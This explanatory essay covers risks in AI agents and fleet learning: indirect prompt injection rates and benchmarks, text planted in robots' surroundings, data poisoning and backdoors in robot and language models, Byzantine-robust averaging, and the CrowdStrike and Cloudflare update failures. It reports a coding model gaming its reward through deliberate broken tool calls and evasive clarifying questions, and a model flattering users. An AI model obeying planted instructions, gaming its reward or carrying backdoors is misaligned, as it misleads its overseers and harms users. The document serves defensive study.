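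Older software mostly keeps instructions and information apart. An e-mail program displays a message but does not follow instructions written in it. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the retrieved pages as one sequence of text and processes it all the same way. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to disregard orders that appear in retrieved material. But this is only a learned tendency, and nothing in the design prevents a sentence on a web page from affecting the model's next action.

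Developers also cannot simply train a model to ignore every instruction in the material it reads. If a user asks an agent to install a printer by following the manual, the agent should follow the manual's instructions. To decide whether to follow an instruction or treat it as information, the model has to infer what the user wants.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion public web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions. They then checked the matches, partly by hand, to exclude articles and tutorials about the subject. They confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. A keyword search misses unusual wording, so the true number is probably higher. Many of the people who planted the instructions had non-criminal aims, such as keeping AI systems from using their content, finding out whether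 a visitor was a bot, or improving their own reputation in AI answers.

The researchers also ran 5,200 trials on 13 models. Smaller models followed the planted text in up to 8% of cases when given a page as plain text. When the page kept its markup (the code that distinguishes headings, comments and paragraphs), the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. So models use structural cues to tell the parts of a page apart, but not reliably.

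### How often attacks succeed

Much of the published data comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and met a test of concealment. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't. Attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, so an operator's models would still share some weaknesses even if they came from several companies.

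Gray Swan turned the attacks that worked on many models into a benchmark. The usual score is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts on a scenario succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for Claude Opus 5, without safeguards specific to prompt injection.

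These scores depend on the attacks as well as the model. Anthropic's earlier system card for Opus 5 reported scores of 2.0% for that model and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a previous version of the benchmark. Both models did worse on the later version, which has more scenarios and newer attacks. The newer attacks are the most likely reason, although Anthropic also changed some of its testing conditions.

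Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks because it learns. It practises on the test scenarios against earlier models before attacking the new one. The results below, from the Fable 5.1 card, show the share of attempts that succeeded. The added safeguards are probes, which inspect incoming text for planted instructions. The browser test also adds a classifier, which blocks dangerous actions.

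| Test | Opus 5, without added safeguards | Opus 5, with them | Fable 5.1, without added safeguards | Fable 5.1, with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade attacker: 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 2.68% | 0.39% | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker: same scenarios and attempts | 90.93% | 18.21% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer's screen: 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios | 0.18% | 0.18% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
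| Browser: 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios | 2.09% | 0% | 2.64% | 0% |

The stronger attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90% on the same 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test and not a forecast, since a real attacker could rarely practise on the exact task and then try 200 times unnoticed. That seems fair, but the result also means that a weaker attacker's low success rate is weak evidence of how a better one would do.

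The Fable 5.1 figures include some requests answered by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a separate safeguard against hacking redirects them. In the stronger coding test, this safeguard increased exposure to attack, since every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

The zeros for browsing are encouraging, but the testers had developed those attacks against an older model. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a similar zero for Opus 5 on an earlier set of 129 scenarios, and also cites OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved.

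Other sources report worse results. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that includes some older models, found that 19.6% of attacked runs ended in compromise according to an AI judge, or 15.4% by a simpler automatic check. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over.

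### Text in a robot's surroundings

Planted text can reach a robot without a network. Barez and colleagues misled robots with prompts they gave the machines directly, as an owner could. A robot that can read may also follow instructions on an appliance label or a wall notice, which any visitor could put there.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) examines how hostile text in a robot's surroundings, such as on a sign, could affect robots that plan with language models. The researchers bypassed the camera and added the text directly to the robot's list of observations. They therefore treat their attack success rates as an upper limit, and expect that errors in reading real signs would reduce the vulnerability but not eliminate it.

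*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) examines hostile text placed in a robot's camera view. A camera above a robot arm photographed a table, and three vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, had to plan how to sort objects into coloured baskets. The researchers tested each model with three layouts, three phrasings of the command, and 20 hostile texts plus a control without one. Ten trials of each combination made 5,670 tests. The arm never moved, so the results reflect only the models' planning, not the motors or any safety system that might have stopped a bad movement. Together, the two studies cover reading and planning, but neither traces the effect of a sign through to a physical accident.

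Cutting a robot's network link does not protect it from prompt injection if it can read text in its surroundings, but it does limit the attack's reach. A sign with malicious instructions can affect only the robots that pass it, whereas a page in a shared database can affect every robot that consults it.

### One bad page in a thousand

Suppose that one page in 1,000 is harmful and that an agent reads 50 pages a day, chosen independently. The chance that a page is harmless is 0.999, so the chance of meeting at least one harmful page in a day is

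1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049, or 4.9%

Over 20 working days it reaches about 63%. Real pages with planted instructions seem to be much rarer. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, the same agent would meet one about every seven years. That rate comes from a broad crawl of the web, though, and an attacker would rather put the instructions where agents are sure to look, such as an inbox.

Now take 1,000 agents. If each reads its own selection of pages, about 49 of them meet a harmful page on a typical day. If they all read the same 50 pages, the average is still 49, but on 95% of days no agent meets one and on the remaining 5% all 1,000 do. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send one e-mail to a thousand inboxes and doesn't need to know who the users are. (Text that makes an agent pass it on to other agents spreads further still.)

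An agent that reads a harmful page may not obey it. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of obeying, about ten will be compromised on a day when all 1,000 read the page. But copies of one model may well respond to the same text in the same way, so the number could be close to zero or close to 1,000.

### Testing a system that will read something new

An inspector testing a welding robot has the whole system in the cell, except for the next workpiece. An AI agent's behavior also depends on what it will read later, and most of that doesn't exist yet. A test shows how the model handled the attacks known at the time. This is why Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can create false confidence, and why the same version of a model can score worse six months later.

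Accidents are also harder to investigate. If the toner agent pays a fraudulent supplier, an engineer who repeats the request the next day may get different search results, or the same page with the planted text removed. Even if the page hasn't changed, an engineer who opens it in a browser may not see the planted text, because about 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that browsers don't display.

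TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends logging the tools an agent called and the resources it accessed. But to reproduce an incident, an engineer needs the content of those resources as the agent received it, not just their addresses. Saving this content takes storage, and it will include private e-mails and documents that need protection.

Saved inputs also make better tests possible. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Gray Swan collected 85 recorded agent runs and replayed each one up to the point where an attacker could have inserted text. Gray Swan then added an attack and observed what the model under test did next. According to the report, replaying a run on a different model can produce unexpected behaviour. Even with the original model, one replay may not be enough, because many systems choose their outputs partly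 at random.

### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to let the agent read only approved sources. Somebody has to maintain the list, and the agent will miss a cheap supplier that isn't on it. The list is little help with e-mail, which is useful partly because strangers can send it. Approved sites also carry text written by other people. About 19% of the injections in the broad web search were in material such as job postings and comments, not in text from the site's operator. A short list also makes agents read more of the same pages. If it cut the share of harmful pages from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, each agent's daily chance of reading one would fall from 4.9% to 0.5%, but all 1,000 agents would probably read it together.

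Operators can also check what an agent reads separately from what it does. Anthropic uses probes to check incoming content and a classifier to check the agent's next action, so an attack has to get past both. Both are statistical filters and can miss attacks. With probes on, the stronger Shade attacker succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in each of the 40 coding scenarios. Filters also block some harmless work, and each false alarm takes up the user's time.

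A stricter version relies on rules that planted text can't override. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a Microsoft design based on information-flow control. In general, such a system labels data by where it came from, keeps the label as the data moves through the program, and refuses certain actions when untrusted data has influenced them. This makes the agent less flexible. It could summarise a supplier's e-mail but might not be allowed to pay the invoice in it, which may be what its user wanted. The separation also does little against false facts. An agent allowed to compare prices from untrusted pages could still choose an offer because of an invented price.

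The last defence is to ask a person before any action that is hard to undo. OpenAI tested a confirmation policy (instructions on when the model should stop and get the user's approval) in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions. With the policy, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs with an unwanted outcome fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, the overall share fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. These tests measured unwanted actions in general, so they don't show how well confirmation works against prompt injection.

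It may work less well there, because the policy is itself text in the model's context and a planted instruction might override the policy. TechRepublic recommends having ordinary application code check every action against the user's permissions, and requiring human approval for payments, data exports and deletions. But a person who has to approve 50 actions a day will probably stop reading them closely, and one who checks each carefully loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save. A moving robot often can't wait for approval, so its designers have to decide in advance which movements it may make based on something it has read.

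## Learning from the experience of a whole fleet

A harmful web page affects an agent only while the page is in its context, but a harmful training example can change the model's weights, and that change remains after the example is gone. With shared learning, the change also reaches machines that were never in the situation the example came from. Useful examples spread the same way, which is why people build such systems.

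### Ten robots and one policy

*SOP* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, describes a system in which robots keep training a shared policy while they work. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes a written instruction, camera images and joint positions as input. The researchers first trained it on about 160 hours of demonstrations, then ran it on ten two-armed robots. Four restocked grocery shelves, three folded laundry and three assembled cardboard boxes.

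Suppose one of the laundry robots keeps missing the edge of a T-shirt. When it is about to fail, a person watching takes control and guides the arm through a correct grasp. After the attempt, the robot uploads the recording, including the correction, to cloud storage. A central learner, a training program in a data centre, draws a batch of examples from the new recordings and the old demonstrations. It then adjusts the policy's weights to bring its movements closer to the good ones. After every 25 adjustments it publishes the new weights, a file of about 780 MB, which the robots usually receive within seconds or tens of seconds. Each robot switches to the new version between attempts, so no recording mixes two versions of the policy. All ten robots, including the four that stack shelves, now have whatever the policy learned from the missed grasp.

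The old demonstrations stay in the training mixture to preserve what the policy could already do. The learner gives the three tasks equal weight, so a busy group of robots can't dominate the training data. Within each task, between 20% and 80% of the examples come from new recordings, and the share rises when the policy does badly on them.

After three hours of this, the policy succeeded in 94% to 98% of attempts, depending on the task. The benefit came from practising on the policy's own mistakes, which people who record demonstrations in advance can't foresee. In one comparison that started from a weaker policy, 80 more hours of demonstrations raised success from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of shared practice raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%.

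Learning was also faster with more robots. On grocery restocking, one robot needed 173.6 minutes to reach 80% success, two needed 126.5 and four needed 71.7. *SOP* describes this as near-linear, which seems generous, since the four robots used 287 minutes of robot time in total, about 65% more than the single robot. But after three hours, the policy trained on four robots reached 92.5% success, compared with 80.5% for the policy trained on one. *SOP* suggests that experience from several robots keeps the policy from adapting to the quirks of one workstation.

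They tested at most four robots in that comparison, and they leave open whether the gains continue in much larger fleets and whether a policy can keep adding skills without losing old ones. People still have to correct the robots or define a reward for each task. The more important limit for safety is that the published algorithm sends weights from training to the robots without testing them first. That may be acceptable in a laboratory with people standing by, but it would be hard to defend for robots on a public street.

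### Ninety-six robots packing phones

Human correction takes more labour as a fleet grows, because somebody has to watch each robot and be ready to take over. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a method called Collective Experience Learning that avoids most of this correction. People train the first version of the policy with demonstrations and corrections. The robots then practise by themselves, and people only mark each attempt as a success or a failure and put the objects back.

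The policy learns to imitate only successful attempts, but failures determine which of them it trains on most. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end. It searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for passages that look similar, typically keeps the ten closest, and makes them more likely to appear in training. If one robot drops a charger while lowering it into a box, the shared policy trains more on recordings of other robots lowering theirs successfully.

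The researchers used a different policy for each of five tasks. They tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data.

| Task | Robots in training | Success before shared practice | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and unplugging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
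| Screwing together a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone and its accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

Six people who operated the robots by remote control did worse than the final policies on every task, by an average of 16.7 percentage points.

Phone packing succeeded 86.7% of the time with 16 robots and 98.3% with 96. With only eight, the policies for phone packing and stool assembly ended up worse than when they started, possibly because eight robots didn't produce enough varied successes to learn from. The choice of examples also mattered. When the researchers used 16 robots and picked successful attempts at random, the success rate for phone packing fell from 79.2% before practice to 64.2%. Pooled experience can therefore make every robot worse even without an attack or a malfunction.

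The 96-robot run lasted a working day and produced 9,834 attempts. Thirty faults affected 22 of the robots but took up only 1.3% of robot time, because the system restarts a failed robot's software while the others carry on. One shortage of computer memory stopped four robots within two minutes of each other, a small common-cause failure. A less visible hazard is that a movement calculated before a robot's software crashed might arrive after the restart. The robot would then act on an outdated view of the table, and the learner would train on a mismatched picture and movement, without any error message. To prevent this, the system labels each message with the process that requested it and discards any that don't match.

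All the robots were the same model, and a larger fleet also collected more data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more robots from that of more experience. The tests also measured task success rather than safety. A yes-or-no label doesn't record how the robot succeeded. Unless the criteria rule it out, an attempt in which the arm packs the phone but swings close to somebody's face counts as a success, and the other 95 robots learn to imitate it. Testing each policy 120 times would probably not reveal such behaviour if it were rare. If it happened once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of seeing it in 120 trials would be about 1.2%, although a fleet of this size would produce it about once a day.

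### A new coding model every five hours

This loop is easier to run in software because nobody has to reset physical objects between attempts. In March 2026, the company behind Cursor, an AI coding tool, explained how it trains its coding model, Composer, on customers' reactions to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this as reinforcement learning on real use. In reinforcement learning, a computer gives each of the model's outputs a score, called the reward, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

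Each cycle begins with a version of Composer that customers are already using. The company collects billions of tokens (words and fragments of words) from their sessions, converts the customers' reactions into rewards and calculates new weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours, which is fast enough that the training data come from the version being trained, or very nearly. Older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

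The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of customers. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. If each gain is real, a company that releases several versions a day can accumulate many of them.

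Composer, an agent that works through tools, also learned to game its reward. The engineers had at first thrown out every example in which it called a tool incorrectly, so a failed task lowered its score but a broken call did not. Composer then began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as bad outcomes.

The other case was harder to spot because it involved asking clarifying questions, which a good programmer also does when a request is unclear. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and code that the model didn't write couldn't lower the score. Composer began to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with an edit kept dropping. The engineers noticed the drop in their monitoring data and changed the reward.

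Jackson and colleagues argue that real use makes such tricks more likely but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas customers who want working code will object, so each trick amounts to a bug report. This argument is partly convincing, but customers can object only to what they notice, and the company found the second trick by watching its own statistics. Customers may also like things that are bad for them, as OpenAI found when an update to GPT-4o made it flatter people. Relying on complaints is also more dangerous with robots, because the first sign of a problem might be an injury rather than a bad edit.

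### Why copies can share what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate in physics, regards this kind of sharing as a basic advantage of digital systems over brains. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) explains that digital computers can run exactly the same model on different hardware. Thousands of copies can each study different data and then average the changes to their weights, after which every copy has what all of them learned. Knowledge that depends on the peculiarities of one piece of hardware can't be shared this way, so the learner has to imitate the teacher's outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". In a 2025 lecture, summarised in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton put the advantage at "millions of times".

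That figure covers only sharing knowledge, not gathering it. A robot fleet can send out a new policy in under a minute, but the robots first have to spend three hours folding shirts, and four robots in the SOP experiment reached the target only 2.4 times as fast as one. Software systems also gather experience faster, because customers supply it.

Sharing weights spreads errors as fast as skills, because a file is copied the same way whatever its weights do. An apprentice who learns a bad habit from a colleague may notice that it conflicts with earlier training, and the habit takes a long time to spread through a whole profession. When a robot loads new weights, they replace the old ones, so it has no earlier training to compare them with. Faster sharing also doesn't help people notice problems sooner. If a company releases a model every five hours and a fault takes a day to discover, four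 or five later versions may already contain it.

Hinton's argument applies to copies of the same model. Robots with different bodies or neural networks can't simply exchange weights, and even *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested moving policies only between robots of the same type.

### Federated averaging

The systems described so far send recordings or customer sessions to a central computer. This is a problem if the data are private, as with medical records or messages typed on a phone. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed federated averaging, which leaves the data on each machine and shares only what the machine learned from them.

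Training goes in rounds. A server picks some of the machines at random and sends them the current model. Each one trains its copy on its own data and returns the new weights, and the server averages them:

w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ stands for the weights from machine k, nₖ for the number of examples it trained on, and n for the total number of examples on all the machines in the round. If two machines have 900 and 100 examples and return values of 0.5 and 0.7 for the same weight, the new value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52. The server then sends the averaged model out for the next round. Because each machine does a lot of training before it sends back its weights, the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than the standard method.

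Averaging two networks may not give a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits, with each network in a pair trained on a different small set of images. The average did better than either network when both had started from the same weights, but was bad when they had started from different random weights. Federated averaging therefore gives all the machines in a round the same starting model, which also fits Hinton's condition that the copies be identical.

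Keeping the data on the machine doesn't make them fully private. With some simple text models, for instance, the update shows which words the user typed. Because the data stay on the machine, the server also can't check whether the examples behind an update make sense. McMahan and colleagues left corrupted updates outside the scope of their work.

### One bad update among ten

Suppose ten robots with equal amounts of data each send the server a change to a single weight. Nine send +1 and the tenth, which has a faulty sensor, sends −20. The average is

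(9 × 1 − 20) / 10 = −1.1

so one robot has reversed the direction in which the other nine wanted to go. It could also have produced any other result. To make the average come out at some value m, it only has to send 10m − 9.

The median, the middle value when the updates are put in order, is still +1. With ten updates there are two middle values, and both are +1. A related rule, the trimmed mean, drops the highest and lowest values, one at each end in the table, and averages the rest. In a real model, the server applies the rule separately to each of millions or billions of weights. The table shows how the rules behave as the number or size of the bad updates grows.

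| Updates from ten robots | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine send +1, one sends −20 | −1.1 | +1 | +1 |
| Nine send +1, one sends −2,000 | −199.1 | +1 | +1 |
| Six send +1, four send −20 | −7.4 | −6.9 | +1 |
| Four send +1, six send −20 | −11.6 | −12.1 | −20 |

Researchers call these rules Byzantine-robust, where a Byzantine machine is one that may send anything at all, whether through a fault or on purpose. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) showed that the error of the trimmed mean is, apart from minor factors, of the order of

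α/√n + 1/√(nm)

where α is the share of bad machines, m is the number of machines and n is now the number of examples on each one. Adding machines shrinks the second term but not the first. A fleet in which 5% of the robots are faulty therefore doesn't become safe from them just by growing.

### What robust averaging does to unusual machines

Now suppose the tenth robot's sensor is fine. The robot works in the only city with icy pavements, and −20 is the right correction for ice. The median is still +1, so the fleet learns nothing about ice. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so no rule based only on them can distinguish a faulty robot from one with rare but valid experience.

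Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured this drawback in an experiment with no bad machines. Twenty machines learned to recognise handwritten digits, some of which were much rarer than others. When every machine had a similar mix of digits, the plain average and the median both reached about 98% accuracy. When the machines had different digits, accuracy with the plain average was 98.75%, but accuracy with the median fell to 80.36%. The model trained with the median had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits.

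The proposed remedy, bucketing, puts the updates into small random groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. These averages differ less from each other than single updates do, so the rule is less likely to discard a good update. But a single bad update spoils its whole group, so the system can tolerate fewer bad machines.

Real institutions differ in more complicated ways. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested eight averaging rules on medical data from groups of four to six hospitals or regions. In a heart-disease group, the robust rules gave the least influence to the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 30 patients in the training data. In a group that classified images of skin lesions, the median gave the largest centre less than half of its equal share, although it held 53.4% of the training images. The discounted members varied in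 size, but their updates all lay far from everyone else's.

Weighting each hospital's updates by the amount of data it held, as federated averaging does, let one hospital control the skin-lesion model. That hospital held more than half of the data, so the weighted median always equalled its update. When it sent harmful updates in a test, accuracy fell almost to the level of random guessing.

Malkani also separated the harm done by bad updates from the loss of good ones, by comparing each attack with a run in which the attacker was absent. When one of the two largest heart hospitals was the attacker, several unweighted robust rules lost 15 to 19 percentage points of accuracy because its honest data were missing, and at most 2.6 points to the attack itself. The filters worked, but the group still needed the data from that hospital's patients. A robot fleet that shuts out its only robot in an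 icy city would likewise lose data it needs.

Centred clipping did better than the other rules. It keeps an unusual update in the average but limits how far it can pull. If the limit in the ten-robot example is 2, measured from zero, the −20 counts as −2 and the average is +0.7. The fleet still moves in the majority's direction, but the icy city's update makes it move a little less far. With equal weights and no attacker, Malkani found that this rule barely reduced accuracy in any of the three groups. When the largest hospital sent bad updates, the rule kept the damage below three points in two groups, but the damage was 8.7 points in the third, a cancer dataset.

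None of these rules helps much against harmful updates that look ordinary. *Fairis* (2026) considers attacks that make a model unfair while keeping its overall accuracy normal. Because these updates lie within the usual range, a filter that looks for outliers lets them through. The same would presumably apply to updates that make a driving policy a little too confident near cyclists but leave it normal everywhere else.

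### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the model learns something its developers didn't intend. The result may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because those tests don't contain the trigger.

Very little data can be enough to plant a backdoor in a robot's policy. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), it took five poisoned demonstrations out of 500, or 1%. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) describes a backdoored robot arm that picked up and placed toy bricks as usual until the trigger appeared, then stopped doing its task. In the 96-robot run, each robot made between about 0.5% and 2.3% of the attempts. One compromised robot could therefore supply roughly the share of poisoned data that was enough in the first study, although a different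 training method might need more or less.

Checking each batch of data before adding it to the pool, for example by training a test model on the batch and looking for bad behaviour, can miss poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 5,000 examples intended to make it answer in German whenever a prompt contained a particular name, although the examples contained no German. A model trained on these examples alone never answered in German. A model trained on the same examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones of the same kind answered in German 72% of the time when the name was present, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned examples alone didn't have this effect.

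Their explanation is that every poisoned example contained both the trigger and the ordinary task, so those examples alone could not link the hidden behaviour to one rather than the other. The clean examples contained the task without the trigger, and this contrast tied the behaviour to the trigger. Unrelated clean data had little or no effect in most of the experiments. The result also held for a more worrying behaviour than using German. After training on examples of cheating on tests, a model gave harmful answers 6.7% of the time when the trigger was present. Mixing in clean examples raised this to 15.7%, while the rate without the trigger hardly changed.

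Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models and a simple image classifier, not robots. But the central learner in SOP also mixes new recordings with a large store of older, clean ones. The effect might also occur without an attacker. Suppose the robots in one warehouse have picked up a bad habit, and every recording from there shows the same green floor. Adding clean recordings from other warehouses could then cause the shared policy to associate the habit with green floors, and tests anywhere else would not reveal the problem. To catch this, a developer has to test the model trained on the full mixture, under the conditions of each site that contributed data.

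Pooling more data doesn't necessarily make poisoned data less harmful. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, regardless of the amount of clean data. In other studies, clean data did reduce the effect of the poisoned data, so it is hard to predict how much poisoned data a given fleet can tolerate.

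### One encounter, a thousand machines

The case for shared learning is strongest for rare hazards. Suppose a delivery robot's camera mistakes a certain kind of mirrored door for open street, and the robot comes across such a door once in 100,000 working days. A single robot would meet one about every 274 years. A fleet of 1,000 would meet one about every 100 days, and after the first encounter all 1,000 robots could respond correctly. If the robots were isolated, each would have to make the mistake before it could learn from it.

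This works only if someone or something supplies the right response. In SOP, a person can take over at the door and demonstrate it. Collective Experience Learning uses a failure to search for similar successes, so it finds no good example if no robot has ever handled such a door correctly. Training also has to preserve the lesson. A plain average gives the one robot a thousandth of the influence, and a median gives it none. Developers therefore have to give rare events extra weight, including any that somebody has recorded or labelled wrongly.

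A fleet also collects faulty data faster than a single robot does. If a camera slips out of alignment and produces convincing but wrong recordings once in 100,000 robot-days, a fleet of 1,000 robots will collect such recordings once every 100 days on average. The error would spoil only one machine's behaviour if the robots were isolated, but through a shared policy it can also spoil the behaviour of the 999 robots whose cameras are fine.

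A bad lesson is also harder to remove than to add. The weights don't show which example led to which change, so engineers have to trace the behaviour back through the stored recordings, if they kept them. By then, robots running the faulty policy will have produced new recordings, and the learner may have trained on those too. Restoring earlier weights removes the error from the robots, but the error will return at the next round of training if the recordings that caused it are still in the training data.

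## Updating every machine at once

After engineers correct a faulty policy, they have to install the new version on every machine. They usually do this with an over-the-air update, which sends new software, settings or model weights through the network. This is much faster than sending a technician to each machine, but it can spread a new fault to the whole fleet just as quickly.

### From build to rollback

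Suppose a robotaxi company wants to change how its cars behave near roadworks. The update typically goes through six steps, and each can fail:

1. Build. Engineers combine the new weights, code and settings into one package. The parts may not fit together, for example if one program supplies 20 values and another expects 21.
2. Test. The engineers run the package in simulation and on test cars. They can miss any situation that nobody thought to include.
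3. Signing. The company adds a digital signature, which it computes from the package and a secret number called a private key. Each car holds a matching public key and rejects packages whose signatures don't fit. A valid signature is evidence that the key's holder approved the package and that nobody has altered it since. It is no evidence that the package works.
4. Staged rollout. A small group of cars gets the update first, and the company widens the group only if nothing goes wrong. Engineers call the first group the canary, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. The group may be too small or too unlike the rest of the fleet.
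5. Monitoring. The company compares the updated cars with the others. It will overlook a fault that affects something it doesn't measure.
6. Rollback. If there is a problem, the company returns the cars to the last version known to work. This fails if a car is too badly broken to connect.

Joint guidance from US and Australian government agencies recommends much the same sequence. Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets* lists planning, development and testing, a rollout to the maker's own staff, and then canary testing. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) says the later phases are meant to let the maker observe the product in real use without exposing every customer to its faults.

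CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, two large internet security companies, were already releasing their software in stages when they caused worldwide failures. In both cases the fault was in a data file, which the company distributed through a faster process.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches customers' computers for signs of attack. Each computer runs a program called a sensor, part of which runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New sensor code goes through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second kind, Rapid Response Content, is a file of patterns for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike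 classed it as configuration data and released it without these stages so that customers would quickly get protection against new attacks.

In February 2024, a new sensor release added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The definition for this detection had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied values for only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why nobody noticed for almost five months. The automated tests had a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. None of the four content releases in March and April used that field either. The program that checks content before release relied on the definition, so it checked the content as if the sensor supplied 21 values.

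At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file with a specific pattern in the 21st field. Sensors tried to read a value beyond the end of the list, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that Microsoft estimated about 8.5 million Windows computers were affected, less than 1% of the total, but that they included machines at hospitals and airlines.

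CrowdStrike withdrew the file after little more than an hour, which protected computers that hadn't received it yet. A computer that had already crashed could recover by itself only if it stayed online long enough after a restart to download the good version. Many crashed again first, and somebody had to repair them by hand, sometimes with a recovery key for the encrypted disk. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the file's release.

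CrowdStrike had relied partly on the success of earlier releases when it sent out the July file, but these were weak evidence because none had used the broken part. A staged rollout would have helped even without a better test. If the file had gone first to 1% of the computers it eventually crashed, it would have crashed about 85,000 in the first stage, probably soon enough for CrowdStrike to stop the release before it reached the rest. The company now releases content to successively larger groups of computers, waiting at each stage, and lets customers decide when and where to install it.

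### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its filters uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a bot. A file lists the traits, called features, that the model uses. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

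Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage of 18 November to a change in database permissions that began at 11:05 UTC. A query that generated a file of features for the traffic software didn't specify which of two databases to use. On the updated parts of the system, it now had access to both, so it returned duplicate entries. The number of features in the file rose from about 60 to more than 200. The traffic software had reserved memory for at most 200, and it stopped with an error when it read the file. From 11:28, visitors to websites around the world got error pages.

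Cloudflare was rolling out the database change gradually, but this didn't contain the damage, because whenever the query ran on an updated part of the database, it produced a bad file that went to the whole network. Five minutes later, the query might run on an unchanged part and produce a good file. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside Cloudflare, describes how the same request might work at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and work again at 11:45. Internal errors don't usually come and go like this, so Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack. An attack seemed more likely still when the company's status page, which ran on another company's systems, happened to fail too.

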